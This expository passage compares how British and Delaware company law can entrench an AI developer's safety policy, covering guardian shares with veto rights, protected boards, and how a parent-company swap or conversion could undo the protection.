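A safety policy is harder to reverse in a British company if ownership is divided and no guardian has special rights. In the example company, either the founders or the investors can block repeal of the safety clause in the articles, provided they vote, and replacing the board does not remove the clause. The articles are public, and any member can petition the court. A British company suits a developer whose founders expect to keep more than 25% of the votes but may lose control of the board.

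Delaware law is most useful to a developer that expects to sell most of its shares but can persuade investors to accept a protected board from the start. The developer can give a guardian the right to elect most of the directors, and stop other shareholders from removing them without cause. The guardian can then prevent the board from proposing a repeal, even if investors own nearly all the economic value. A British company can come close by giving the guardian's share extra votes or restricting other shareholders' votes, but its lawyers have to work around section 168.

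Where one parent owns every share, Delaware offers little more protection than Britain. In a single day, the parent can replace the subsidiary's board, have the new directors propose repealing the policy, and approve the repeal as shareholder. In either place, giving a guardian one share with a suitable veto makes more difference than the choice of jurisdiction.

The guardian also needs a veto over moving the company. British start-ups sometimes create a new Delaware parent to attract American investors, and the members swap their shares for shares in it. If the guardian swaps its share too, the parent becomes the British company's only owner, and entrenchment no longer protects the clause. A Delaware company can convert into a company of another state with the approval of its board and a majority of its votes, unless the charter requires the guardian's consent.
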